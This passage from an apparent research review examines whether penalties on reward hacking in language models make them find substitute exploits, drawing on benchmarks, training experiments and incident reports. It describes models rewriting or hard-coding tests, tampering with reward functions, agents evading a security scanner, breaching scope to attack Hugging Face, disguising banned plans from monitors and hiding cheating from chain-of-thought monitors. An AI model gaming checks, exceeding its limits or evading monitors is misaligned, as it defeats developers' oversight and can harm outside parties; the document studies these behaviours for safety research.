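For about the first ten steps, the models rewrote the tests in many attempts, but mostly added new checks that their own programs then failed. They switched to honest attempts until around step 25, then went back to rewriting the tests, this time replacing the checks with print statements that couldn't fail. By the end of training, Phi-4-mini cheated on 99.9 per cent of test problems when it could, and Llama-3.2-3B on 78.9 per cent. Each model went through the same three phases with all five random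 seeds.

The early technique faded because it rarely earned the reward for passing, not because anyone had banned it. But an exploit that earns nothing because it fails affects training in much the same way as one that earns nothing because of a penalty. The experiment therefore suggests what could happen after a successful ban if honest work earns little reward.

Wu and Tang tested that condition. When they used easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly and never went back to cheating, while Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer, still went back to it. They also limited how many correct attempts could count towards each update. The lower the limit, the sooner both models went back to cheating. As in the calculation with exploit B, honest work persists only while it earns enough reward compared with the exploit.

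They then tried penalties while still letting the model rewrite the tests. One penalty used a shortcut score, which measures how closely the model's internal activity resembles its activity when it reads sentences about taking shortcuts. Attempts that scored above their group's average lost part of their reward. At the lower of two strengths, Phi-4-mini still cheated 84 per cent of the time. Doubling the strength reduced this to 24.9 per cent, and increasing it further made little difference.

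The reward values explain much of this. A successful cheat earned 3.5 points. Under the weaker penalty it could still earn up to 1.75, more than the 0.5 for an honest program that compiled but failed a test. The stronger penalty made the reward for a penalised cheat negative. Some cheating may have survived because the penalty depended on how an attempt's shortcut score compared with its group's average. When every attempt in a group cheated, those with below-average scores kept their full reward.

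Beigi and colleagues found that an exploit can return quickly even after correct grading has almost eliminated it. They replaced the faulty tests used to train their cheating model with complete ones. Within 20 steps, cheating fell from 40 per cent of attempts to 6 per cent, and later to 3 per cent. After 80 steps they brought back the faulty tests. Cheating reached 25 per cent again in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. A developer relying on this kind of suppression would need to keep the better tests in place for the rest of training.

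### Selected or chosen substitutes

In most of these experiments, the policy couldn't read about the ban. Beigi and colleagues didn't tell their model which exploits they had closed, and Dynalize's penalties affected only the reward. Any new substitute therefore had to spread through changes to the weights, which makes training-time selection the natural explanation. But selection may have strengthened an understanding of the tests along with the habit of exploiting them. Beigi and colleagues regularly showed their model finished programs and asked how the tests might wrongly accept them. The model got better at describing the remaining exploit 12 to 17 steps before it began using that exploit more.

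SocioHack differs because the bans were in the prompt, where the model could have read them and planned around them. Repeated prompting tests this separately by showing the model the same kind of growing list of bans without changing its weights. Under that method, exploits after the first added only 11 percentage points to recall on the real rules, fewer than under reinforcement learning or one-pass sampling. The model also wrote its plans without reasoning beforehand. When Liu and colleagues showed it pairs of plans and asked which would score higher, it was right 53.7 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. There is little sign that it chose substitutes by comparing their expected scores.

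The distinction is harder to draw in a case from commercial training. Cursor, a company that makes a coding assistant, used to discard training examples in which its model, Composer, issued an invalid command. Composer learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided a negative reward. Cursor then began counting these examples as failures. At some point, Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, which also let it avoid a negative reward. Cursor doesn't claim that closing the first exploit led to the second. Training selected both habits, but to use broken commands selectively, Composer had to identify, during the task, which problems it was likely to fail.

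## Whether trained models look for permitted substitutes while they work

AlphaZero is both gradient-trained and a maximiser, but its programmers wrote its search. If gradient descent can build a search into the network, the network might work around a ban that was not part of its training.

### Networks that learn to plan

Gradient descent sometimes produces something like a search. One network learned to draw the path through 9-by-9 mazes and then worked on a 33-by-33 maze. Its intermediate output suggests that it marks the dead ends and fills them in a little further at each step until only the path is left. The method can connect any two points, so it is technically an optimiser, but it is useful only for mazes.

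The evidence from Sokoban is stronger. In this puzzle game, the player pushes boxes onto targets, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable. A type of network introduced in 2019 plays the game well, and plays better when given extra time to compute before moving. Its training is model-free, and Turner limits his claim about reward to that kind of training. Extra time might help for reasons other than planning, so Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans in the activity inside one of these networks.

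The researchers trained probes, very simple classifiers that try to read a particular fact from a network's activity. For each square of the board, a probe predicted whether the network would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. The probes did far better than similar probes given only the board, which implies that the network represented its own future pushes. Over the whole board, the predictions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. In one level, the network first planned the obvious route, then replaced it with a longer one because the first was unworkable. The researchers could also make the network carry out a different plan by changing the activity that encoded a plan.

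Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by their predicted consequences and acts on them. This definition doesn't require explicit maximising. A network that drops failing routes and keeps the first one that works would meet it without maximising anything. The probes did not reveal a score for each route.

In the example with three options, a maximiser that can't use exploit A always moves to exploit B, while a planner that accepts any workable plan might choose B or honest work, depending on which it finds first. Sokoban-style planning can therefore produce a substitute for a banned behaviour, but doesn't guarantee one.

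A model can search for a permitted substitute at run time only if it can detect the ban during the task, for example through a rule in the prompt, a locked file or an action that keeps failing. The Sokoban network could plan around a wall because the wall appeared in its input. A network can't do this with a penalty that exists only in the training reward.

### Rules in the prompt and protected tests

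Language models that use tools often meet bans of this kind. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) tested how eight models respond to them. They altered the tests for programming tasks to contradict the written descriptions, told the models to follow the descriptions, and counted every pass as cheating. Some tasks came from LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming puzzles, and others from SWE-bench, a set of faults in real software projects. The models' weights stayed fixed throughout.

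On the LiveCodeBench tasks, the researchers compared four prompts, all of which banned changing the tests. OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 cheated on more than 85 per cent of the tasks under the two loosest prompts. The strictest prompt also told the models to stop if they found a faulty test, and not to shape their code to pass it. Under that prompt, o3 cheated on 33 per cent of the tasks and GPT-5 on 1 per cent, compared with 92 per cent for GPT-5 under a looser prompt.

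The models in this comparison had no tools for editing files, so the ban on changing the tests barely restricted them. They instead wrote strange programs that passed the tests, even though the tests demanded two different answers to the same input. Cheating remained very common when only one exploit was banned, but a broader instruction nearly eliminated it in GPT-5. A system that optimised only for passing tests would have ignored that instruction too, because breaking it carried no penalty, so something other than passing the tests must have influenced GPT-5's behaviour. The broader instruction also gave the models the option to stop and report the fault, which may have helped as much as the prohibition.

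The same instruction reduced cheating much less on SWE-bench, where the models had more tools and worked on larger programs. GPT-5 cheated on 66 per cent of the tasks under the loose prompt and 54 per cent under the strict one, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 cheated on 55 and 50 per cent. Some of these cases may have been mistakes. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote one program that contradicted the task's description and justified it by saying that it preserved compatibility with older software. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether the model had misunderstood the task.

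Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating almost to zero but made the models worse at the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved performance on those tasks, but the models could still cheat in ways other than editing the tests. The read-only restriction worked particularly well against Claude Opus 4.1, which had cheated mainly by editing tests, while GPT-5 and o3 had used a wider range of methods.

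If Claude Opus 4.1 had been choosing the best available exploit, making the tests read-only should have had little effect on how often it cheated, since other methods still worked. Its behaviour looks more like a habit of editing tests, which the protection blocked. However, the benchmark counts only successful cheats, so a model that tried an unfamiliar exploit and failed would get the same score as one that worked honestly.

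The researchers then let the models end a task and flag it for a human. On the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, this cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12 per cent, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Flagging a task passes no tests, so a system that chose only by test results would never do it. Much of the cheating by GPT-5 and o3 seems to have come from having to keep submitting programs when they had no acceptable one. Allowing repeated attempts also increased cheating, though by less. Averaged over all the models, the rate was 33 per cent with a single submission and 38 per cent when the models could try again after failing.

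### When honest work is possible but laborious

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tests whether models choose an exploit when honest work would also succeed, which impossible tasks can't show. It gave 13 models tasks that they could complete honestly, such as searching logs, cleaning data and speeding up programs, but that also offered natural shortcuts. In one task, a file near the input contained the answers. In another, the automatic check covered only the form of a report, not whether the model had done the work behind it. The prompt did not mention cheating.

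Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 used no exploits on the standard tasks, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero used them in 13.9 per cent of cases. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and pretraining as R1-Zero, used them in 0.6 per cent. V3 was then trained mainly to imitate good answers, while R1-Zero was trained with reinforcement learning. R1-Zero used exploits far more often than V3 in all four families of tasks.

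The defenders would expect this gap if reinforcement learning strengthens either particular exploits or a general tendency to look for them. But the two models differ in all of their later training, so Thaman treats the comparison as evidence of an association. V3's training on good answers may have made it less likely to use exploits, and R1-Zero had no such training.

Thaman also ran the tasks in a hardened environment that put unnecessary files out of reach, checked the output more strictly, and protected the files used in grading. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent, while the success rate hardly changed, from 83.2 to 82.8 per cent. In one log-searching task, o3 had copied the answers from a stray file in two steps, when the honest route took about eight. Once the file was out of reach, o3 did the search honestly and did not turn to another exploit.

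Hardening closed many exploits at once, unlike the single bans in Yudkowsky's story. The most effective single measure reduced exploitation by 41.5 per cent, and all the measures together reduced it by 87.7 per cent. These figures can't show whether a model that lost one exploit switched to another, because it may already have been using the others on different tasks.

Another comparison gives more direct evidence of how the models choose. Thaman made the tasks harder, with more data, tighter limits and additional checks, but left the same exploits available. A typical successful honest run then took 23 tool calls instead of 12, and all 13 models used the exploits more often. R1-Zero's rate rose from 13.9 to 22.3 per cent, o3's from 11.8 to 19.6 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from zero to 1.8 per cent, though this last increase is too small to be reliable by itself.

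Exploitation also rose sharply when Thaman linked tasks into chains of five or more. The fifth task is the first that the grader checks against data the model can't see, so the model can't confirm that its honest work has succeeded. Together, these results suggest that models turn to exploits when honest work takes more effort or its success becomes uncertain.

In *ImpossibleBench*, models cheated more on the impossible versions of easy tasks. This seems to show the opposite, but honest work never passes in that benchmark, however easy the original task was, while cheating in a complicated project still requires the model to understand the project. The two ways of making the SWE-bench tasks impossible differed similarly. GPT-5 cheated on 76 per cent of tasks when a test required one wrong value, which is easy to satisfy, and on 54 per cent when the tests contradicted each other. In both benchmarks,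 cheating succeeded most often where it was easy compared with the alternative.

Some of the models' written reasoning also includes this comparison. Among models with readable reasoning, 72 per cent of the exploit episodes included an explicit justification. One model wrote that changing how the benchmark measured its program would be "simpler and more reliable than rewriting the algorithm". This compares two options by effort, much like the short list of plans that Turner attributes to ordinary human decisions, and doesn't survey everything the model could do. A written justification may also not reflect what caused the choice.

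### Agents that kept looking

Newer models can spend hours or days on a single task, which gives them far more opportunities to look for a way around a restriction. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model designed for such long tasks. The company's earlier models would stop and return to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying.

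In one evaluation, the model had instructions to share its results only on an internal messaging service, but the benchmark's rules called for a public post. The model spent about an hour finding a weakness in the restrictions and then posted publicly. Earlier models had given up on posting. In another case, an automatic scanner blocked one of the model's actions, and the model repeated the action in a form the scanner didn't detect. It said in its reasoning and to the user that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

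The scanner case closely matches Yudkowsky's description, because the new action served the same purpose and differed mainly in ways needed to avoid the block. It required none of the self-deception in Soares's story of an AI that evades its own aversion. The comparison with earlier models suggests that persistence made a difference, although the new model may have just been better at finding weaknesses. OpenAI gives no rate for either kind of behaviour. It also reports that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training the model to remember them kept it within its limits for longer. Forgetting might explain some breaches, but not the scanner case, because the model's action there was adapted to the block.

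A larger incident occurred in July 2026 while OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents, separate runs of its models, on computer security exercises. Each exercise permitted only one specified method, and the designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets could not be beaten that way. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what followed. METR is an organisation that evaluates AI models, and its investigators worked at OpenAI for six days.

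Many agents with impossible tasks looked for other ways to get a passing mark. About 1,200 agents made contact through a channel OpenAI had not approved, and around 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They seem to have mainly been trying to learn how the exercises were scored. This doesn't meet Turner's criteria for reward optimisation, since an agent with an impossible task cannot choose between completing it and getting the reward.

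The agents soon found a way to produce correct answers without completing the exercises. But they believed the scorer would check how they had obtained an answer and reject it if they had broken the rules, so they put a lot of effort into making improper answers look legitimate. OpenAI had not set up any such check. The agents' belief in a ban was enough to make them look for a version of the exploit that the ban would allow, even though no penalty during the exercise had taught them to do so.

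Some agents weighed costs and benefits in their reasoning, as an explicit maximiser would. One abandoned a planned trick because it estimated that the trick would help in fewer than 5 per cent of cases and might spoil its result in more than 20 per cent. Others joined the attack without a clear idea of how it would help them, hoping to find something useful. One agent recognised that the attack was outside its permitted scope but continued, giving the reason "task impossible, peers doing it". Some risked failing their own tasks to collect information for the others.

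METR used AI agents to classify why each of 100 agents joined the attack at its busiest time. An agent could have several reasons. Ninety-seven joined to get access to the scorer or information about it, 44 to explore whatever opportunities they found, 25 to follow an assignment from another agent or take a share of the work, and 21 to help their peers. These numbers are rough because the investigators didn't have time to check the classifications carefully.

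The incident shows that trained models can look for substitutes during a task, but not how common this is. METR's transcripts come from agents that used the unapproved channel, so they reveal little about the many agents that did not. Some of those may have stopped when their permitted route failed. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, and METR relied heavily on AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. The investigation also cannot separate searching during the task from the effects of earlier training. OpenAI has said that agents had been using similar channels during training since May, so some may already have been in the habit of looking for one.

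### Payoff, persistence or habit

These models might have been comparing the payoffs of their options, as in Yudkowsky's argument. Or they may have learned in training to persist until something passes, regardless of its payoff. They may also have repeated familiar tricks from training, or copied what other agents were doing. These explanations can be combined. For example, a model could keep searching after a failure because it had learned to persist, draw its first few ideas from habit, and then briefly compare them to choose one.

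The evidence for comparison comes mainly from the harder tasks in Thaman's benchmark and from agents that wrote down estimates of their chances. Comparison is hard to reconcile with GPT-5 being willing to flag a task and give up a pass, unless the model also valued following its instructions. Persistence explains why cheating rose when models could resubmit and fell when they could stop, but not why a model picks one substitute over another. Habit explains why read-only tests worked against Claude Opus 4.1, but it does little to explain why agents worked at length to defeat a check they had only imagined.

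The explanations also call for different remedies. If models compare payoffs, designers have to make honest work more attractive than every exploit the models can think of. If the cause is persistence, giving models a way to stop and ask for help would help more. If habit is the main cause, blocking the few most familiar exploits might be enough, at least until a model learns new ones.

An experiment could test whether a model compares rewards, acts from habit or merely persists by varying how many points a substitute exploit earns. Suppose a prompt bans exploit A but leaves B, which the model uses often, and C, which it rarely uses. B and C take equal effort, and the prompt states how many points each one earns. The experimenter freezes the model's weights and gradually raises C's points from below B's to above them. A model that compares rewards should switch to C once C earns more than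 B, and should return to honest work if both exploits earn less than honest work does. A model acting from habit should keep using B. A merely persistent model should use whichever exploit succeeds first, and should try exploits more often after its honest attempts fail, regardless of how many points the exploits earn.

Neither benchmark made this comparison. Thaman changed the difficulty of honest work but not the value of the exploits, and harder work also produces more failed attempts. Both payoff comparison and persistence therefore predict more exploitation on hard tasks. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to make every run fail the same number of times before offering the substitute, then vary only the reward for the substitute.

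## Penalties that reduce a whole class of behaviour

Baldo and colleagues acknowledge that Dynalize, whose penalties were sometimes narrow, cannot prevent an exploit before it occurs, because each penalty responds to something the policy has already done. A penalty that generalised to a whole class of exploits would also reduce those nobody had noticed, so developers would not have to find every exploit themselves. The calculation with a shared willingness to cheat shows how a penalty could generalise in this way, but experiments are needed to establish whether this happens in trained networks.

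### What would count as a class

A penalty on deleting tests may make a model stop deleting them even in programs it has never seen, but the model has then learned only not to delete tests. To show that the penalty reduces a whole class of behaviour, an experimenter must measure a behaviour that training did not penalise and that uses a different technique or belongs to a different task. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety testing, warns against pooling distinct kinds of reward hacking into one rate. A pooled rate could halve because one exploit vanished while another became slightly more common.

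The choice of baseline matters just as much. Suppose a model originally hard-codes answers in 5 per cent of its programs, then picks up bad habits that raise this to 20 per cent. Further training raises it to 50 per cent, or to only 30 per cent if developers penalise test deletion. With the penalty, the model still hard-codes more than it did before the further training, and six times as often as it did originally. This shows that the penalty slowed the habit's growth, but the rate would have to fall below 20 per cent to show that the penalty had removed part of the habit.

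Even a very low rate of cheating could have several explanations. The model may have the ability and opportunity to cheat but refrain. It may never have acquired the habit, or it may have lost the skill. It may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently elsewhere.

One way to tell a model's inclination to cheat from its ability is to ask it to cheat, as EleutherAI did in its fine-tuning experiments. GPT-OSS models used exploits outside their training examples significantly more often whether or not they were asked to, but Qwen models used them more often only when asked, so they had apparently gained the ability without the inclination. The same comparison would be useful after a penalty, because a model that cheats only when asked still has the ability but not the inclination, while one that fails even when asked may have become less capable.

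*EvalSafetyGap* adds that a sound report should state how many independent runs it covers, how the researchers decided what was an exploit, and whether the behaviour persists once the loophole is closed. Few reports of experiments with penalties include all three.

### A number puzzle with editable tests

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) comes close to a direct test. The researchers gave language models an arithmetic puzzle stored in two files. One file contains numbers and a target, such as 6, 83, 96 and 10 with a target of 57, and the other contains a test that checks the answer. The model must combine the numbers, using each exactly once, to reach the target, but it can also edit both files. One model rewrote the test so that it accepted anything. Another couldn't reach 57, so it changed the target to 175, which it could reach. Because the researchers could check every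 answer against the original puzzle, they knew exactly how often each model cheated.

When the researchers applied reinforcement learning directly to eight models, rewarding any answer that passed the test, only two learned to cheat in these ways and the others got better at the puzzle. The researchers then fine-tuned the honest models on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, 1.2 per cent of which happened to cheat. The fine-tuned models still almost never cheated, but reinforcement learning could now strengthen the little cheating they did, and one of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ended up cheating on 96 per cent of puzzles.

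The model also exploited tests more often in ordinary programming. On HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, the researchers showed the model up to three tests per problem and hid the rest. They then looked for programs that copied answers from the visible tests. One problem was to find the largest number smaller than n that divides n. The visible tests used 3 and 7, which are both prime, so the right answer to each was 1, and the model wrote a function that always returns 1. Among programs that passed the visible tests, the share with hard-coded answers rose from 3 per cent in the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 38 per cent after reinforcement learning on the puzzle. The puzzle had rewarded changes to files, not hard-coded answers, so training on one exploit had encouraged another.

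The researchers repeated the reinforcement learning with a penalty for tampering. An honest solution earned 1, a failure 0, and a successful cheat 1 − p, where p was 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. Comparing the files is enough to detect this kind of tampering, so the penalty didn't depend on the model's written reasoning. All three penalties kept tampering below 20 per cent. Hard-coding also fell, and larger penalties reduced it more, from 38 to 15 per cent on HumanEval and from 14 to 3 per cent on LeetCodeDataset, which is harder.

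This meets the requirement that both the technique and the task be different. It is good evidence that a penalty can affect behaviour it doesn't target, and hard to explain if the network treats each exploit separately. But even in the better of these results, the penalised model hard-coded answers on HumanEval five times as often as the original model. The penalty may have limited how far a learned habit spread without teaching the model any general prohibition.

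A comparison with the fine-tuned model before reinforcement learning would help to settle this. Khalifa and colleagues report that hard-coding increased at both stages, so that model's rate was between 3 and 38 per cent. If it was above 15 per cent, the penalised training removed some of the hard-coding that fine-tuning had introduced; if it was lower, hard-coding still increased under the penalty, but by less than without it.

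The model may not have developed a habit of tampering, which would explain the results at least as well as restraint does. The penalty applied from the start of reinforcement learning, when the model hardly ever tampered, so it mainly kept tampering from becoming common. When the researchers instead removed the cheating examples before fine-tuning, tampering stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning without any penalty, and the model solved about 78 per cent of the puzzles, its best result under any condition. The possibility that the model recognised a test explains the results poorly, because it kept hard-coding answers quite openly.

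Part of the drop may come from how the rate was calculated. The rate is the number of cheating programs divided by the number that passed the visible tests, so a model that improves at honest programming will have a lower rate even if it writes just as many cheating programs. This can't easily explain the whole drop, because with the number of cheats unchanged, the rate would fall from 38 to 15 per cent only if the model passed about two and a half times as many problems. Another language model judged which programs were cheating, and its agreement with human reviewers was moderate to substantial.

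### Why a small penalty was enough

Penalties worked here even though a cheat always earned more than an honest failure. An explicit maximiser that could not solve a puzzle would still cheat at p = 0.75, because 0.25 is more than 0.

Gradient training compares each attempt with the average for the same puzzle. Suppose the model makes eight attempts: four honest solutions, one cheat and three failures. Leaving out the reward for correct formatting, a penalty of 0.25 gives the cheat a reward of 0.75 against an average of about 0.59, so training still makes cheating more common. A penalty of 0.75 gives the cheat 0.25 against an average of about 0.53, so training makes cheating rarer. A penalty below 1 can therefore be enough when the model often succeeds honestly. The 0.25 penalty also works once honest solutions have raised the average above 0.75.

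The penalty does little to discourage cheating on puzzles that the model never solves honestly. If one attempt cheats and seven fail, the cheat still scores above average at any of these penalties. Khalifa and colleagues used GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the size of the penalty cancels out here too. The weak effect on these puzzles may explain why some tampering survived. It also suggests that the penalty would reduce other exploits less in a model that is less skilled at the original task.

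Warnings in the prompt suppressed tampering faster than penalties did, but under the stricter warning, which prohibited any trick, the share of puzzles the model solved fell to zero. A low rate of cheating means little in a model that has stopped solving the puzzles, so the penalty results are better evidence of restraint than the warning results.

The most surprising treatment was inoculation prompting, which tells the model about the loophole during training and instructs the model to exploit it. The model cheated almost all the time when given this instruction, but almost never after the researchers removed it. So a model can be trained heavily on an exploit without becoming generally inclined to cheat, if the training also ties the exploit to a particular request. How far a habit spreads depends on what the network associates it with, as Turner's revised account of reward would predict.

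### Correcting an earlier exploit

An older study, Anthropic's *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), retrained a model that had already learned bad habits. The researchers first trained the model on a series of tasks with increasingly serious exploits, beginning with flattery of the user's political views. The model sometimes went on to rewrite its own reward function, although it had not been trained to do that. When the researchers retrained it not to exploit the earlier tasks, it tampered with its reward less often, but did not stop.

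This experiment comes closer to testing whether a correction can remove a habit, because the model had already learned to exploit the tasks before the researchers began correcting it. They corrected flattery and measured how often the model edited a reward function, which is technically a very different behaviour. Restraint or a weaker general inclination to cheat could explain the reduction. However, tampering was rare even before the correction, so the experiment provides little evidence about how strongly a correction affects an exploit the model uses regularly.

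A more recent experiment found partial transfer between very different exploits. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), one system, the Hacker, learns to exploit a reward, and another, the Auditor, learns to detect the exploitation. A version of the method trained on sycophancy reduced the gaming of coding tasks from 61.3 to 48.2 per cent, which left nearly four-fifths of the gaming in place.

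The bad habit spread much more readily than its correction. Training the Hacker on sycophancy alone raised its gaming of coding tasks from 4.2 to 28.3 per cent, and training it on coding alone raised its sycophancy from 36.2 to 58.7 per cent. If this is generally true, developers can't assume that penalising one of two linked exploits will undo the damage done by rewarding the other. The two results come from different kinds of training, however, so the percentages aren't directly comparable.

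It is also unclear whether the policy itself generalised or only the Auditor did. The Auditor's ability to detect exploits transferred well between sycophancy and a preference for long answers, but poorly between either of these and coding, where it scored 0.55 to 0.62 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The reductions in reward hacking followed the same pattern. The policy may have become more restrained in general, or the Auditor may simply have learned to recognise some features that different exploits share. In the second case, the benefit might disappear without the Auditor.

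Results from EleutherAI and from Khalifa and colleagues suggest that the kind of training also matters. Fine-tuning on examples of exploits didn't make EleutherAI's Qwen models use other exploits unless they were asked to. Qwen3-8B hard-coded only 3 per cent of its passing HumanEval programs after fine-tuning on the puzzle solutions, but 17 per cent after reinforcement learning. In this family of models, a general inclination to cheat may develop mainly when cheating earns reward, and examples alone may not be enough. If so, a penalty could do the most good during reinforcement learning.

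### Correcting a fault on several tests at once

A correction may generalise better if developers measure its effect in several ways from the start. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner used AI agents to look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of fault, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, repeatedly proposed a method, trained a small model with it for about half an hour, and received the model's scores on three to five benchmarks for the targeted fault.

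For each benchmark, the researchers calculated the fraction of the gap between the original score and a perfect one that the method closed. They combined these fractions with a geometric mean, which multiplies the numbers and takes a root. A method that closes 40 per cent of the gap on each of three benchmarks scores 0.4, but one that closes 90 per cent on two and nothing on the third scores zero. A method that corrects only a narrow version of the fault therefore scores zero, whereas suppressing the detected exploit is enough to avoid an ordinary penalty.

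The researchers also hid one benchmark per fault from the agents. For all ten faults, the highest-scoring method improved the model on this hidden benchmark. When the agents optimised a single benchmark instead, the improvement did not generalise. This gives some support to Armstrong's suggestion that a model can learn what a varied set of corrections have in common, even if it would not learn this from any one of them alone.

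The hidden benchmarks differed in how much generalisation they required. For power seeking, the model met new games from a collection it had already been scored on, which shows generalisation to new scenarios but hardly to a new class of behaviour. For reward hacking, the scored benchmarks included tampering with a grading rubric, while the hidden one used text adventures in which the player could gain reward by acting unethically. Both the technique and the task changed, so this counts as class generalisation under the stricter definition.

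Few of the methods were penalties. Almost all the methods for sycophancy trained the model to imitate its own unsycophantic answers, and 95 per cent of those for power seeking used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the better one more likely relative to the worse. Like a penalty, preference optimisation makes the bad response less likely, but it also specifies what should replace it.

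The best method for reducing deception shows how developers can control which other behaviours a correction spreads to. The model knew certain facts but contradicted them under pressure, for instance when a user offered a $200 tip for an agreeable answer. Training it to ignore whatever a user adds to a question would have reduced the deception, but might also have taught it to ignore legitimate instructions. The agent therefore wrote pairs of examples that differed only in whether an added statement was true. The model had to continue from the true statement and correct the false one. Contradicting every added statement would have failed on half of the examples, so the model could only succeed on both by distinguishing true statements from false ones.

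Chen and colleagues also tested each selected method with Petri, a program in which one language model invents new scenarios and holds conversations with the model under test. The methods reduced the relevant fault in almost every comparison and worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large as the originals. A change in the models' general tendencies seems the best explanation for most of the improvement, because the agents had never optimised these conversations in the main experiments.

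Lost ability may explain some of the reduction. Scores on a test of following instructions fell for all ten faults. The drop was between 9.5 and 12 points for five of them, including jailbreaks (where a user disguises a harmful request) and prompt injection (where a document contains instructions that the model should ignore). A model that follows instructions less reliably will also follow fewer harmful ones. The method for reward hacking lowered the score on mathematics problems by 10 points. All these drops were within the margins of error, but the margins were so wide that a method could lower a score by about 11 points without being disqualified.

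The agents' own cheating is unlikely to explain the gains. The rules forbade training on benchmark data, and a monitor rejected methods that broke the rules. The researchers still confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases. In ten of these, the agents tried to get data that copied a benchmark's format past the monitor, and in eight they tried to disguise a forbidden plan. These agents were looking for a version of a banned strategy that would escape detection, as one would expect from Yudkowsky's argument. None of the disguised methods reached the top three, and the only cheat that did was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked.

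For much larger models, the researchers rejected any method that made the model more aware of being tested. In one such run, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. About 2,400 examples raised the alignment score to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. Rejecting those methods makes it less likely that the score rose because the model recognised the test. But the run optimised the Petri score itself, so the score is weaker evidence of generalisation than it was for the small models.

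### Teaching the reason for a correction

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports a correction that did not generalise. Anthropic trained a model on situations very similar to an evaluation in which its models could resort to blackmail. The model then blackmailed much less often in the evaluation, but its score on a separate automated assessment of alignment did not improve. Anthropic considers this kind of training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much less common in general. The model probably learned what to do in a familiar kind of situation rather than general restraint, and it could have done so without recognising the situation as a test.

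Other training generalised further, although it looked less like the evaluation. Anthropic trained Claude on documents about the principles it wants the model to follow and on fictional stories in which AI systems behave admirably. Both improved alignment in situations very unlike the training material. Anthropic also found that examples of good behaviour were often not enough, and that its best methods taught the model to explain why some actions were better than others. These methods did more than penalise bad behaviour, so their success doesn't show that a penalty alone would have generalised as far.

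A separate experiment shows that the reasons behind preferences can affect how models generalise from them. Anthropic gave models documents describing the values behind a set of preferences, then fine-tuned all the models on the same examples of preferences about cheese. Models given different documents extended those examples to different values in subjects such as art and transport. Models given the documents but not the cheese examples generalised less well, so both the documents and the examples contributed.

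The cheese experiment bears on Armstrong's worry that a list of patches may fit more than one rule, because models trained on identical examples generalised differently depending on what they had learned beforehand. The same penalty might suppress a whole class of exploits in one model and only the detected form in another. Developers could try to influence how a model generalises from a penalty by explaining its purpose before they apply it, though the experiment tested preferences and not exploits that earned reward.

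A model can do well on held-out tests and still have serious problems. In its assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic acknowledges that its audits before release gave no warning of misalignment so severe. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a faulty security exercise that has no permitted solution. When honest work can succeed in an audit, a model may have little reason to cheat, so a low rate of cheating there doesn't show what the model would do when honest work fails.

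## Penalties that teach concealment or hold only where they are applied

A penalty can lower the measured rate of cheating without changing the real rate. This happens when a policy learns to cheat in ways the detector misses, or stops cheating only in the situations training covered. Either result looks like success to a developer who relies on that detector or tests only in those situations.

### Penalising reasoning that reveals a cheat

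Language models that reason in writing sometimes state a plan to cheat in their chain of thought before they carry it out. Developers could have a second language model, the monitor, read this reasoning during training, and lower the reward whenever the monitor finds such a plan.

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a reasoning model on programming tasks whose tests it could pass without writing a working program, and penalised reasoning that revealed cheating. With light pressure, the model cheated less and did more of the work properly, but with strong pressure it went on cheating and its reasoning no longer revealed the cheating.

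The early benefit supports the critics. The penalty applied to words about cheating, but cheating itself also became rarer, presumably because the model's reasoning still guided its actions. The later effect resembles the example with a shared willingness to cheat. Once open cheats are rare, they draw few penalties, while any remaining quiet cheats still earn full reward.

A developer who watches only the monitor's score can't tell these two stages apart, because the score improves in both. In Zhou and Tao's *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026), runs that ended with the same median score of zero cheated in between about 9 and 94 per cent of attempts. Under each penalty, the runs with low and high cheating rates differed only in their random seed.

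### Why concealment doesn't require a schemer

Reward can train a model to hide its cheating even if the model doesn't know about the monitor, want to keep cheating or decide to keep quiet. A model's sampled attempts will include cheats whose reasoning varies in how much it gives away. Training strengthens the ones that the monitor misses, even if no attempt contains any thought about monitoring, as with the detected and undetected forms of exploit A in the worked example.

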